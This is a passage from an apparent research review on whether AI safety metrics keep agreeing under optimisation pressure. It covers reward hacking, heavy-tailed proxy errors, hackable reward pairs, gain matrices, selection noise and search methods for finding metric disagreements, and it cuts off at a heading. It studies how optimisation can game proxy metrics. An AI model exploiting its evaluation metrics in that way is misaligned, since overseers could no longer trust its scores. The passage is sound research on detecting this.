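The mild result for the best of 1,000 existing systems depends on the normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. In a **heavy-tailed** distribution, the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the value grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studied how heavy tails affect a proxy equal to a true value plus an independent error.

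If the error has light enough tails and the true value has no upper limit, selecting for higher and higher proxy scores raises the true value without limit. But if the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true value of the selected systems eventually falls back to the average of the whole population, because a huge score is then most likely due to a huge error.

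The result can be worse for a pair of metrics. In the invented example, B equals 2*v* − A. If style is heavy-tailed, strict enough selection on A brings average substance back to near zero while A keeps growing, so B falls without limit.

The correlation between A and B does not show whether this will happen. Suppose style follows Student's *t*-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed, scaled so that its standard deviation is still 1. The correlation is still 0.8. With 1,000 candidates, the one that scores highest on A will more often than not score well on B too. With a million, the highest scorer on A will typically score about 67 on A, nearly all of it from style, and about −67 on B. If style were normally distributed, its expected scores would be about 15 on A and 12 on B. A test with 1,000 candidates could therefore easily miss a failure that is almost certain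 with a million.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found a similar collapse in a simulation, again with a correlation of 0.8. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose stated preferences drift towards whatever they have already seen. The measure and the goal use the same formula for the user's satisfaction and differ in a single parameter, which makes the measure underestimate the drift. Among 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the highest score on the goal was 56,539, but the version that scored highest on the measure scored only 986 on the goal. The simulation shows that a measure can agree well with a goal overall and still select a version that scores far below the best on that goal, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple model is not compelling evidence about real systems.

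Developers often try to limit such problems by penalising a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the model's outputs have changed. Kwa and colleagues prove that the problem can still occur under this penalty when errors are heavy-tailed, because a model can gain a lot from very rare outputs. For example, if a model adds 1,000 points of style to one answer in a thousand and leaves the rest unchanged, its average A score rises by one point and its average B score falls by one point. The penalty for this change is small if such answers were not too improbable to begin with.

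Whether real metrics have heavy-tailed errors is largely an open question. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which are trained to predict human ratings and used to score another model's outputs during its training. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, although one test, on random text, was ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues take this as a sign, but not proof, that the errors are light-tailed too. Results from two reward models are only weak evidence about safety benchmarks.

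Many safety metrics are percentages, which can't have heavy tails in the strict sense because they can't exceed 100. This limits how far two metrics can diverge, but they can still disagree. For example, a model that refuses everything gets the best possible score on a refusal benchmark and the worst on an over-refusal benchmark.

Even light-tailed errors can be unsafe, because they may depend on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact except for systems whose true value lies between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of true value, and its tails are light. Yet when only the systems with the highest proxy scores are selected, nearly all of them come from this middle group, so their average true value never rises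 much above 1. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a dependence like this explains why earlier experiments found that training too hard on a reward model made answers worse, even though reward models appear light-tailed.

Majka and El-Mhamdi show that dependence between the error and the goal can reverse the usual role of the tails. In one of their examples, the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is lowest, and strict selection drives the goal to its minimum faster when the error has a lighter tail. So a developer can't judge the danger from the shape of the error distribution without also knowing which systems have the large errors.

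### Pairs that can never conflict

A pair of metrics would be safer if improving one could never lower the other. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when such pairs exist. They work in reinforcement learning, where a **policy** is a system's rule for choosing actions and a reward function scores each action in each situation. A policy's score, *J*, is its expected total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less.

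Two reward functions are **hackable** relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

Switching from π to π′ improves one score and worsens the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are **unhackable**. Reward functions can still be unhackable if a switch raises one score and leaves the other unchanged.

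Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and earns one point of true reward per room. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. The proxy becomes hackable if it counts only the attic, because it then scores cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which earns two points of true reward instead of one.

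Even the proxy that counts two rooms fails once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on this proxy and 1 on the true reward. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only when a coin lands heads, has an expected score of 0.5 on both. The second robot therefore scores higher than the first on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

This is an instance of a general result. Over the set of all stochastic policies (policies that may choose at random), two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same score. The argument is simplest when a policy may toss a coin at the start and stick to the result:

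1. Suppose two reward functions are unhackable and neither is constant. Then some policy is best on both, and some policy is worst on both.
2. Mix these two policies, playing the best with probability *λ* and the worst otherwise. As *λ* rises from 0 to 1, both scores rise steadily from their minimum to their maximum.
3. Take any other policy. Its score on the first reward function matches that of the mixture at some value *λ* = *α*, and its score on the second matches at some value *λ* = *β*.
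4. If *α* and *β* differ, a mixture halfway between them beats the policy on one reward function and loses to it on the other, so the pair is hackable after all.
5. So *α* and *β* must be equal for every policy, which means that both reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that can't remember an initial coin toss. It also holds among policies that score close to the best on the proxy, and among nearly deterministic policies. Two metrics that fit this framework and differ in any real way will therefore conflict somewhere, even among high-scoring systems.

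Finite sets of policies are an exception. For any reward function and any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is another reward function that is unhackable with the first, not constant, and not equivalent to it. But the theorem guarantees only that such a reward function exists, not that two metrics already in use are unhackable on a finite set of models. That is easy to check by looking for two models that the metrics rank in opposite orders. The benchmarks with negatively correlated rankings have such pairs, so they are not unhackable.

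### Where the theorem does not fit safety metrics

The near-impossibility result assumes finitely many situations and actions, and a score that is an expected sum of rewards. An average judge score over fixed prompts fits these assumptions well enough if answers have a maximum length, but many other safety metrics do not. An F1 score is a ratio of counts, and an attack success rate based on the best of 392 attempts is not a simple average over single answers. Some tests of faithful reasoning compare a model's answers to two versions of a question, so they do not score answers individually.

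Without this assumption, the conclusion can fail. Suppose one metric is a model's refusal rate and another records only whether that rate is at least 90%. Raising one never lowers the other, but they are not equivalent, because 91% and 99% get the same result on the second metric. So for metrics that don't meet the assumption, the theorem doesn't prove that a conflict must exist, but it doesn't rule one out either.

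Where the theorem does apply, it gives little indication of how likely a conflict is. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition particularly strict, and Skalse and colleagues say it may be too strict. In the invented example, A and B put about one in five random pairs of existing systems in opposite orders, so they are hackable from the start, but picking the best of 1,000 still raises both. Skalse and colleagues also note that the definition treats both directions of disagreement alike, although a behaviour that scores badly on the target metric and well on the other is usually harmless because optimisation is unlikely to find it.

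### How much a correlation guarantees

A looser definition leaves room for weaker guarantees. Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) count something as reward hacking only if a policy optimised for a correlated proxy ends up with a lower true reward than a reference policy, such as the system before training. Building on their work, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a lower limit on how much of a gain must carry over. For two metrics with correlation *r*, if optimisation raises the target metric by *g* standard deviations, the held-out metric changes by at least

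*r* × *g* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(*χ*² − *g*²)

standard deviations. The term *χ*², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far optimisation has moved from the original distribution. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as optimisation concentrates on outcomes that used to be rare.

The limit shows how quickly a correlation of 0.8 stops guaranteeing a gain in B as selection on A becomes stricter. Suppose A scores are normally distributed and a developer picks a system at random from the top half by A. Then *χ*² is 1 and *g* is 0.80, so B must rise by at least 0.28 standard deviations on average, however else the two metrics are related. If the developer picks from the top tenth, *χ*² is 9 and *g* is 1.75, and the lower limit is −0.06, so the correlation no longer guarantees any gain. B would rise by 1.40 if style were normally distributed, but the developer would need to know more than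 the correlation to rely on that.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough rule based on their results for errors that follow a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution. With a correlation of 0.9, they suggest that selecting more strictly than the top 49% can be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995, which no pair of safety benchmarks is likely to approach.

Liu and colleagues' limit also assumes that the optimised system does only things that the reference system sometimes does. When this assumption fails, the correlation does not constrain the held-out metric, which could be arbitrarily low. The assumption fails when a search takes style far beyond anything in the existing systems.

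### When maximising a proxy does harm

These results don't establish whether we should expect harm in a typical case. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth looks for general conditions under which we should, using a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020). In the model, a state of the world has several features, each with a minimum, and every feature uses up limited resources. True utility depends on all the features, while the proxy depends on only some of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that maximising the proxy eventually pushes every feature it omits to its minimum. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, the optimiser could reduce it and use the freed resources to increase one that the proxy includes.

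Neth's example has two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. True utility is *x* + *y*, the proxy is *x* alone, neither feature can fall below zero, and the resource limit is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. The best feasible state has both features at about 3.32, for a utility of 6.64. Maximising the proxy leads to *x* = 4.25 and *y* = 0, for a utility of 4.25. This is a loss if both features started at 3, for a utility of 6, but a small gain if both started at 2, for a utility of 4.

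In the second case, the gain may be much larger partway through than at the end. From a start of 2 and 2, an optimiser can raise *x* to 4 without changing *y*, which increases utility to 6. The resource limit then binds, so raising *x* by the last quarter of a point lowers *y* by two points and utility falls to 4.25. If *x* is the target metric and *x* + *y* the held-out one, a check partway through training would find excellent gain transfer shortly before most of it disappeared.

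Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had proposed a condition called Compactness, under which maximising the proxy becomes arbitrarily costly if the minimum of some omitted feature is low enough. Neth objects that the minimum may not be that low, as the start at 2 and 2 shows. The condition also excludes any utility function with a worst possible value, although proxies can clearly fail when there is a limit to how bad things can get. He offers two replacements:

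- **Minimal Balance** holds if every state with the highest possible true utility has some omitted feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then can't produce the best outcome, but it may still improve on the starting point.
- **Actual Balance** holds if some omitted feature starts above its minimum and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the starting point. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than doing nothing.

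The start at 3 and 3 satisfies both conditions. The start at 2 and 2 satisfies only Minimal Balance.

Neth considers Actual Balance plausible because the world is usually at least somewhat well-rounded. A university department that maximises its number of publications may gain at first, but no number of papers makes up for a complete lack of significance. Similarly, training on a narrow metric may harm a model that is already reasonably good at what a held-out metric measures. A poor model has less room to get worse, so the same training is more likely to improve both metrics.

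Maximising a proxy does no harm in this model if the best state already has the omitted features at their minimum. Neth gives an example with the limit *x* + *y* ≤ 5, true utility *x* + 2*y* and *y* as the proxy. A unit of *y* adds twice as much true utility as a unit of *x* and uses the same amount of the limit, so minimising *x* also maximises true utility. Optimisation may also do no harm if it stops early, because the results concern only the long run and don't show when the damage begins. Neth suggests stopping as soon as true utility starts to fall, but admits that this can be hard to detect. A held-out metric could help detect the fall if it covers the features that the target metric omits.

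The model also assumes that the features compete for resources, which is reasonable for a department's time but less certain for a language model. Optimising a language model against a refusal benchmark that ignores tone creates no pressure towards rudeness unless rudeness helps it refuse or politeness makes refusing harder. Experiments are needed to show whether two safety properties compete in this way.

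More optimisation doesn't always mean more harm, either. Lo and Zhao model an agent that generates variants of itself, keeps the one closest to an evaluator's target and learns from it. When the target is wrong, the agent's true loss settles at a fixed level above zero, and generating more variants only makes it settle sooner. Behaviour in their model is a number between 0 and 1. If the agent starts at 0.4 and the true optimum is 0.6, the initial loss is 0.081. With a target of either 0.5 or 0.2, the evaluator would report steady progress, but the true loss would fall to 0.020 in the first case and rise to 0.382 in the second.

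## How can agreement under optimisation be tested?

To test whether two metrics agree under optimisation, researchers have to optimise a system for one and then measure both. Validating a metric on existing behaviour is not enough, as *The learner who does not learn* (2026) found with a metric for language models that act as tutors. The metric detected differences in an audit and would have done well on a published checklist for construct validity. But it scored every activity as if the learner's condition never changed, so the plan with the highest possible score repeated a single activity five times. Educators objected to the repetition, which the metric could not detect. When the researchers revised the metric to let the learner's condition change, repetition no longer scored highest, but the repetitive plans still scored above the original ones.

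### The gain matrix

The test starts from one system and a family of metrics with the same label.

1. Fix the items, scoring rule and aggregation of every metric in the family. Divide each metric's items into one set for optimisation and a fresh set for measurement.
2. Score the starting system on the fresh items of every metric.
3. Optimise a copy of the system for one metric, using only that metric's optimisation items. The choice of optimiser matters, because a weak search may miss disagreements that a stronger one would find.
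4. Score the result on the fresh items of every metric, and subtract the starting scores.
5. Return to the starting system and repeat steps 3 and 4 with each of the other metrics as the target.
6. Enter the changes in a **gain matrix**, with a row for each target metric and a column for each metric measured.

The diagonal of the matrix shows how much each metric rises when it is the target. The other cells show how much of that gain transfers to each of the other metrics. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this design on metrics of faithful reasoning, although one metric took too much compute to be used as a target.

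A gain matrix can reveal a fault only if some metric in the family detects it. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, examined a driving benchmark whose main score gives no weight to driving in the correct direction. When they shifted 42 planned routes sideways, so that the car drove against the direction of traffic for 8.8 metres on average, the score changed by only 0.00002. Reinforcement learning on this score raised it for both sizes of the ReCogDrive planner but lowered their compliance with driving direction. Another planner, NoRD, improved on both the score and compliance. The main score alone would not have revealed this difference, because it rose in every case.

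### The recovered share

Gains on two metrics are hard to compare directly, because the metrics may use different scales and one may be harder to raise. The **recovered share** avoids this by comparing metric B only with itself:

recovered share = (gain on B after optimising for A) / (gain on B after optimising for B).

Suppose a developer has two refusal metrics, A and B. During a search for a higher A score, A appears to rise by 12 points, but on fresh items it rises by only 9, while B rises by 3. A separate search for a higher B score raises B by 10 points and A by 6 on fresh items.

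| Target metric | Gain on A, fresh items | Gain on B, fresh items |
|---|---|---|
| A | +9 | +3 |
| B | +6 | +10 |

Optimising for A recovers 3/10, or 30%, of the gain on B that optimising for B directly would give. Optimising for B recovers 6/9, or 67%, of the gain on A that optimising for A directly would give. The 3 points of A's apparent gain that disappeared on fresh items were **selection noise**. They arose because the search chose a version partly for its chance success on the search items.

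The same calculation works for the sycophancy experiment by Cheng and colleagues. Training against validation achieved about 48% of the improvement in indirectness that direct training did (37 of 77 points), while training against indirectness achieved about 75% of the improvement in validation that direct training did (53 of 71). These shares are rough because the question sets before and after training were different. A meaningful share can't be calculated for the acceptance of users' framing, because direct training did not improve it. A gain transfer of zero to such a metric could mean that the metrics disagree, or only that this kind of training can't improve the second one.

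### Selection noise

A search that keeps the highest-scoring of several candidates favours those that were lucky on the items used to score them. Suppose four equally good candidates each have an even chance of passing each of 16 items. Each score has a standard error of 12.5 points, and if the errors are independent, the highest-scoring candidate will look about 13 points better than it is, on average. With 256 items, it will look about 3 points better.

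Real searches show errors of similar size. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. Each round produced four rewrites, and the best replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on a selection set. With 16 items in that set, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256 items, it was 1 to 5 points higher. The tasks were classification and mathematics rather than safety, but a safety metric based on pass-or-fail items has the same statistical problem.

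Established tools can also overstate gains. When Hu and Tang gave GEPA, a program that evolves prompts, 16 validation items for a banking task, it reported a gain of 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2 points.

Selection noise makes two metrics seem to disagree more than they do, because it inflates the target metric but not the held-out one, which the search never uses for selection. Without fresh items for A, the developer in the example would compare a gain of 12 with a gain of 3. Noise in the direct gain on B would also distort the recovered share. If the search for B had produced a measured gain of 13 points when the real gain was 10, the share would be 23% instead of 30%.

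Scoring on a few unused items removes the bias but leaves a lot of random error. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused items removed the average overstatement and cut the typical error in the measured gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. In the example, an error of 5.7 points in B's gain would put the recovered share anywhere from about −27% to 87%, even if the direct gain of 10 were exact. Hu and Tang estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

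Small tests can also produce false alarms about safety. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on its own answers. Refusal appeared to drop by 10 points, but only because the test had too few items.

Testing on fresh items from the same metric can't expose every false gain. If a model has learned to exploit a quirk of metric A's judge, its score on A will rise on fresh items too, and only a metric without that quirk can show the problem.

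### Several budgets and both directions

A result at one level of optimisation pressure may not hold at another. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this with a model small enough to calculate exactly. The model has five possible outputs, each with a true reward and a proxy reward, and the average true reward starts at 0.31. One optimiser could freely change the outputs' probabilities. As it pushed harder on the proxy, the average true reward rose to about 0.67 and then fell to 0.40. With a second optimiser, which selected among outputs, it rose to 0.68 and then fell towards 0.10. A researcher who tested the second optimiser at only one level of pressure could find a large improvement or serious harm, depending on the level.

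The remedy is to measure the gain matrix at several budgets. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats a search's performance as a curve across budgets. For each budget, the curve gives the expected score, on fresh data, of whatever the search returns.

The recovered share also requires the two searches to apply comparable optimisation pressure, which equal numbers of scoring calls do not guarantee. When Hu and Tang gave GEPA 1,000 scoring calls, a run with 256 validation items made only a tenth as many attempts to revise the prompt as a run with 16. If metric B has many more items than metric A, the same number of scoring calls will put less optimisation pressure on B. The gain from optimising B directly may then be too low, which would make the recovered share too high.

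Testing each metric as the optimisation target matters because one may cover only part of what the other measures. If metric A counts only refusals of openly harmful requests and metric B also counts refusals of disguised ones, optimising for B may raise A much more than optimising for A raises B. A researcher who optimised only for B might conclude that the metrics are interchangeable.

Some studies test both directions but then average the results. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), the researchers trained agents on scores from GPT-5 mini and evaluated them with Qwen 3 32B, then did the reverse, with three random seeds. Using a separate judge for evaluation is a good check against agents learning one judge's quirks, but averaging over the two judges hides any difference between the directions. The researchers also did not score the trained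 agents with the judge used in training, so the study provides no direct gain from which to calculate a recovered share.

### Gains that any training might produce

Two training runs with the same target can end very differently. For one self-training method, Xu, Yan and colleagues counted how many problems a model lost for each one it gained. The ratio ranged from 0.55 to 1.53 across random seeds, so a single run could make the method look either helpful or harmful overall. Repeated runs show whether a difference between two cells of the gain matrix is larger than this variation.

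Evaluation results can change without any training. Xu and colleagues ran the same evaluation twice on an unchanged model, with one answer to each of 200 mathematics problems. In the second run, the model failed nine problems it had solved in the first and solved six it had failed, even though they had set it to choose the most probable answer each time. Most of these changes came from the way the server processed requests in batches. Repeating an evaluation on an unchanged model shows how much a metric varies by chance.

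To measure the effects that training has regardless of its target, researchers need an untargeted run, which uses the same training procedure with a reward unrelated to any metric in the family. Comparison with an unchanged model can't isolate these effects. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and researchers still disagree about the reason. Possible explanations include a side effect of the training algorithm and earlier exposure to the benchmark's questions.

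Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that the response to random rewards also depends on the prompts. They trained a version of OLMo-2 on questions made of random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% accuracy. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. An untargeted run should therefore keep the prompts and amount of training the same and change only the reward. It should also be repeated, because results can vary widely between runs. In another of their experiments, 16 runs with random rewards gained an average of 4.5 points, but the best rose from 13.5% to 80%.

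These experiments measured mathematical accuracy, so they don't show how far random rewards would move a safety metric. But the correction could be substantial. If an untargeted run raised B by 2 points in the invented example, optimising for A would account for only 1 of the 3 points B gained, and optimising for B would account for only 8 of the 10. The recovered share would fall from 30% to 12.5%. For a search that selects among finished candidates, picking one at random provides the untargeted comparison.

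Researchers should also measure general ability before and after optimisation. About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined largely tracked capability, so two such metrics could rise together because the model became more capable. Sun and colleagues found that training for faithful reasoning also raised accuracy on one of their two question sets in every configuration. A model damaged by optimisation can also look safer on AgentHarm because it fails at harmful tasks.

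These controls multiply the number of runs. A study with four metrics and five runs per target needs 20 targeted runs and perhaps five untargeted ones, even if it measures several budgets from checkpoints within each run. The cost is manageable for small models. Xu and colleagues' most expensive control, using several random seeds, added $282, and three of their seven controls cost nothing because they reanalysed existing data.

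Researchers use some controls much more than others. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) reviewed 90 papers on self-improving AI and found that 90% used at least partly held-out evaluation, but only 37% included a comparison with a matched budget. The 37% figure is rough because coders agreed on that item only 67% of the time.

### One metric computed in two ways

Two metrics can also appear to disagree because of a software fault. If a developer computes a refusal score one way during training and another way in the final evaluation, a gain may disappear for reasons unrelated to the model.

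Zhang, Nie and Zhao (2026), in *Metric Aggregation Divergence*, found this fault in EpidemiOptim, a published toolbox that searches for policies to control epidemics. Its evolutionary search scores policies with random exploration switched on. The program then rescores the best policies with exploration off and chooses one by adding up normalised costs, a rule that the search never used. Zhang and colleagues built a simplified version with the same structure and ran it 500 times. In 64.2% of the runs, the final stage chose a different policy from the one the search had ranked first.

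The competing policies were fairly similar, since both involved strong suppression of the epidemic and differed mainly in when to start. The threshold for starting was about 2%, and the policies differed on it by an average of 0.44 percentage points. But they disagreed even though the intended outcome had not changed.

When every stage used the same scoring function, the disagreement disappeared in all 100 checks. This is true by construction and doesn't show that the chosen policy was better. Zhang and colleagues point out that a shared function can be consistently wrong.

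More data fixes selection noise but would not fix this fault. In a separate simulation, Zhang and colleagues found that the difference between two scoring formulas predicted ranking reversals about four times as strongly as the amount of random noise did. The fault is harmless when the formulas rank candidates almost identically. In a simulation of businesses where two formulas had a rank correlation of 0.991, the chosen policy never changed in 300 runs.

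None of these simulations involved language models, but the check is easy to apply to those models. Before claiming that two metrics disagree, researchers should run the whole process once with the same scoring function for the target metric at every stage, and confirm that each stage selects the same system.

Researchers should also keep the conditions around the scoring function fixed. Zhu and colleagues compared driving planners before and after optimisation, using two methods of carrying out a plan in the same simulation. One replayed the planned path, and the other modelled a car trying to follow it. Some gains under one method were losses under the other, although the scoring settings were the same.

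### The test proposed in EvalSafetyGap

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, proposes a controlled test of optimisation pressure. Researchers would take one fixed version of a model and vary the amount of reinforcement learning, while keeping the data and evaluation as constant as possible. They would then record both the score that the training targets and a separate measure of safety. They would state in advance what pattern they expect and what result would count against it.

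Ulurmak and Kurban did not run this test. Their data cover ten models from different developers, and they estimated 13 of the 70 scores from indirect evidence. They treat such comparisons as descriptive, and reserve causal claims for studies that change the optimisation and measure the effect, or that also explain the mechanism.

They also require the separate safety measure to use different items and a different judge from the target score. Noise in this measure can still look like disagreement, so they recommend repeating the measurement.

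The proposal covers several levels of optimisation but includes no run that optimises for the separate safety measure. It could therefore detect a divergence, but not measure what share of the achievable safety gain the original training had missed.

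## Which search methods can find disagreements between metrics?

An optimiser can only reveal disagreements on the outputs or systems it reaches, so a test's result depends partly on the search method. Some methods raise one metric and measure what happens to the other, as a developer would in practice. Others search for the largest gap between the two metrics, wherever it occurs.

These goals can lead to different systems. In the invented pair where metric A is *v* + *s* and metric B is *v* − *s*, the gap is 2*s*, which is very large for a system with a lot of style and almost no substance. But such a system may score badly on A, in which case optimising for A would not produce it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* therefore distinguishes the largest gap among all reachable systems from the gap that an optimiser encounters while raising its target score.

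### Counterexamples by hand

The easiest method is to think of a system that would score well without having the property. The Counterfactual Test, a metric for the faithfulness of explanations, has a simple counterexample of this kind. In the test, a model classifies a text and explains its answer. The tester then inserts a word and runs the model again. If the word changes the answer, the new explanation should mention it, so the score is the share of answer-changing words that the new explanations mention.

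*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from the model Qwen2.5-72B. Adding "exultantly" to a sentence about a school trip changed the model's answer, and the explanation passed because it used the word. Adding "greyish" to a description of a building also changed the answer, but the explanation failed because it left the word out.

An explainer that repeats its whole input gets a perfect score because it mentions every inserted word, even though its explanations don't show which words mattered. A later metric, the Correlational Counterfactual Test, avoids this problem by measuring the correlation between whether an explanation mentions a word and how much that word shifted the model's answer. An explainer that mentions everything shows no such correlation.

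Siegel and colleagues generalised the trick into a definition. Suppose a metric compares *E*, which records what the explanations mention, with *I*, which records how much each inserted word affected the answer. The metric is **α-gameable** if some model can score α on it while *E* and *I* are statistically independent. They proved that the Counterfactual Test is 1-gameable on every dataset, so a model can get a perfect score with explanations that carry no information about which inserted words affected the answer. The correlational test is at most 0-gameable.

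One valid counterexample is enough to show that two metrics can disagree, but failing to think of one is very weak evidence that they always agree. A proof can give stronger evidence because it rules out a whole class of counterexamples, though it doesn't cover cases outside that class. For example, the theorem on the correlational test covers only completely uninformative explanations, but metrics can also diverge on explanations that are merely wordy.

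A simplified version of the correlational test, the phi-CCT, makes this easy to calculate, because it records only whether each word changed the answer. Let *h* be the share of answer-changing words that the explanations mention, *f* the share of other inserted words that they mention, and *k* the ratio of answer-changing words to others. The Counterfactual Test score is simply *h*, while the phi-CCT is

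√*k* × (*h* − *f*) / √[(*hk* + *f*) × ((1 − *h*)*k* + 1 − *f*)].

Suppose one inserted word in ten changes the answer, so *k* is 1/9.

| Invented explainer | Answer-changing words mentioned | Other words mentioned | Counterfactual Test | phi-CCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 50% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Wordy | 90% | 60% | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| Repeats everything | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | no correlation |

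Making the explanations wordier raises one score by 40 points and nearly halves the other, even though the explanations remain somewhat informative. In this case, there were already signs of this disagreement in ordinary models. Across 75 models and a range of prompts, Siegel and colleagues found that the phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variation in the correlational test, while the original Counterfactual Test accounted for only 9%.

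### Best-of-*n* selection

Best-of-*n* selection doesn't require knowing how a metric might fail. The researcher generates *n* candidates, such as answers to a prompt or copies of a model trained from different random seeds, and keeps the one that scores highest on metric A. The researcher then scores that candidate and a randomly chosen one on fresh items from both metrics. Most of the work is in producing the *n* candidates and scoring each on A. Metric B can take much more work per candidate, because it is applied to only two.

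Best-of-*n* sampling stays fairly close to the original system. The KL divergence between the selected outputs and the original ones is at most log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, where *n* is the number of candidates. This bound is 1.4 for 10 candidates, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000, so a tenfold increase in candidates raises it by only a little over 2.

Best-of-*n* can find a disagreement between metrics only if the original system already sometimes produces outputs on which they disagree. In the five-output model from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, the rarest output has a probability of 0.5% and the highest proxy reward, but a true reward of only 0.1. The figures below are calculated from the model's exact formula for best-of-*n*.

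| Candidates | Chance of selecting the rarest output | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 4% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 39% | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With eight candidates the two rewards still seem to agree, but with 100 the true reward is already slightly lower than at the start.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) developed activation probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal state to flag attempts to misuse it for cyberattacks. They trained each probe design from 100 random seeds and kept the probe with the lowest error on validation data. They then measured its error on test data, which contained different kinds of prompts.

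The chosen seed's test error was only 0.008 lower on average than that of the seed ranked in the middle on validation data, and 0.003 lower for the typical design. Switching from the simplest design to the best one reduced test error by 0.039. Selecting on validation score often missed a seed that did much better on the test data. This shows how little of a selected gain may transfer when the candidates are copies of one design. It doesn't establish a conflict between the two error measures, since the gain was still positive.

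### Maximum differentiation

**Maximum differentiation** constructs a disagreement between metrics, rather than relying on one to appear among the samples as best-of-*n* does. Wang and Simoncelli (2008) proposed it in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* to compare formulas that predict what people perceive, such as the contrast or quality of an image. The steps for two metrics are as follows.

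1. Choose a starting example and score it on both metrics.
2. Hold the first metric at its starting value, and change the example until the second metric is as high as possible. Then go back to the start and make the second metric as low as possible. The first metric gives both results the same score, and the second gives them very different ones.
3. Swap the metrics and repeat step 2.
4. Show people each pair and ask which example has more of the property.

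If people can easily tell which of two examples has more of the property, a metric that scored them equally is wrong about that pair.

Wang and Simoncelli illustrate this with a bright square on a darker background. One metric defines contrast as the difference in brightness, and the other divides that difference by the background's brightness. Suppose brightness ranges from 10 to 100, and the search starts with a background of 20 and a square of 40. The difference is then 20 and the relative difference is 1.

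| Metric held fixed | Change to the other metric | Background | Square | Difference | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | Raised | 10 | 30 | 20 | 2 |
| Difference | Lowered | 80 | 100 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Relative difference | Raised | 50 | 100 | 50 | 1 |
| Relative difference | Lowered | 10 | 20 | 10 | 1 |

If people see much more contrast in the first image than in the second, the simple difference is a poor measure of contrast. If they see much more contrast in the third than in the fourth, the relative difference is a poor measure too.

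Most metrics are too complicated to solve this way, so the search moves in small steps. Let *g*₁ and *g*₂ be the gradients of the two metrics, the directions in which each rises fastest. To raise the second metric without changing the first, the search moves in the direction

*g*₂ − [(*g*₂ · *g*₁) / (*g*₁ · *g*₁)] × *g*₁,

which is *g*₂ with the part that would change the first metric removed. After each step, a small correction brings the first metric back to its exact starting value.

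Wang and Simoncelli used this procedure on two measures of image quality. Mean squared error averages the squared pixel differences between a distorted image and the original, while the structural similarity index compares their local patterns. They produced 200 pairs from ten photographs at ten levels of distortion, and five people chose the better image in each pair. At medium and high distortion, people told apart images with equal squared error much more reliably than images with equal structural similarity. This favoured structural similarity, but some images with equal structural similarity also differed visibly in quality, and at high distortion people disagreed about which was better.

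The search can take a lot of computation, and this version requires metrics with usable gradients. It can also get stuck where no small step improves the example, even though a better one exists elsewhere. Wang and Simoncelli therefore warn that the result may be uninformative when people can't tell a pair apart, though a visible difference is evidence against the fixed metric however the search found it. They also note that the constructed examples may be highly unnatural. It may then be better to restrict where a metric applies than to abandon it.

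### Controversial sentence pairs

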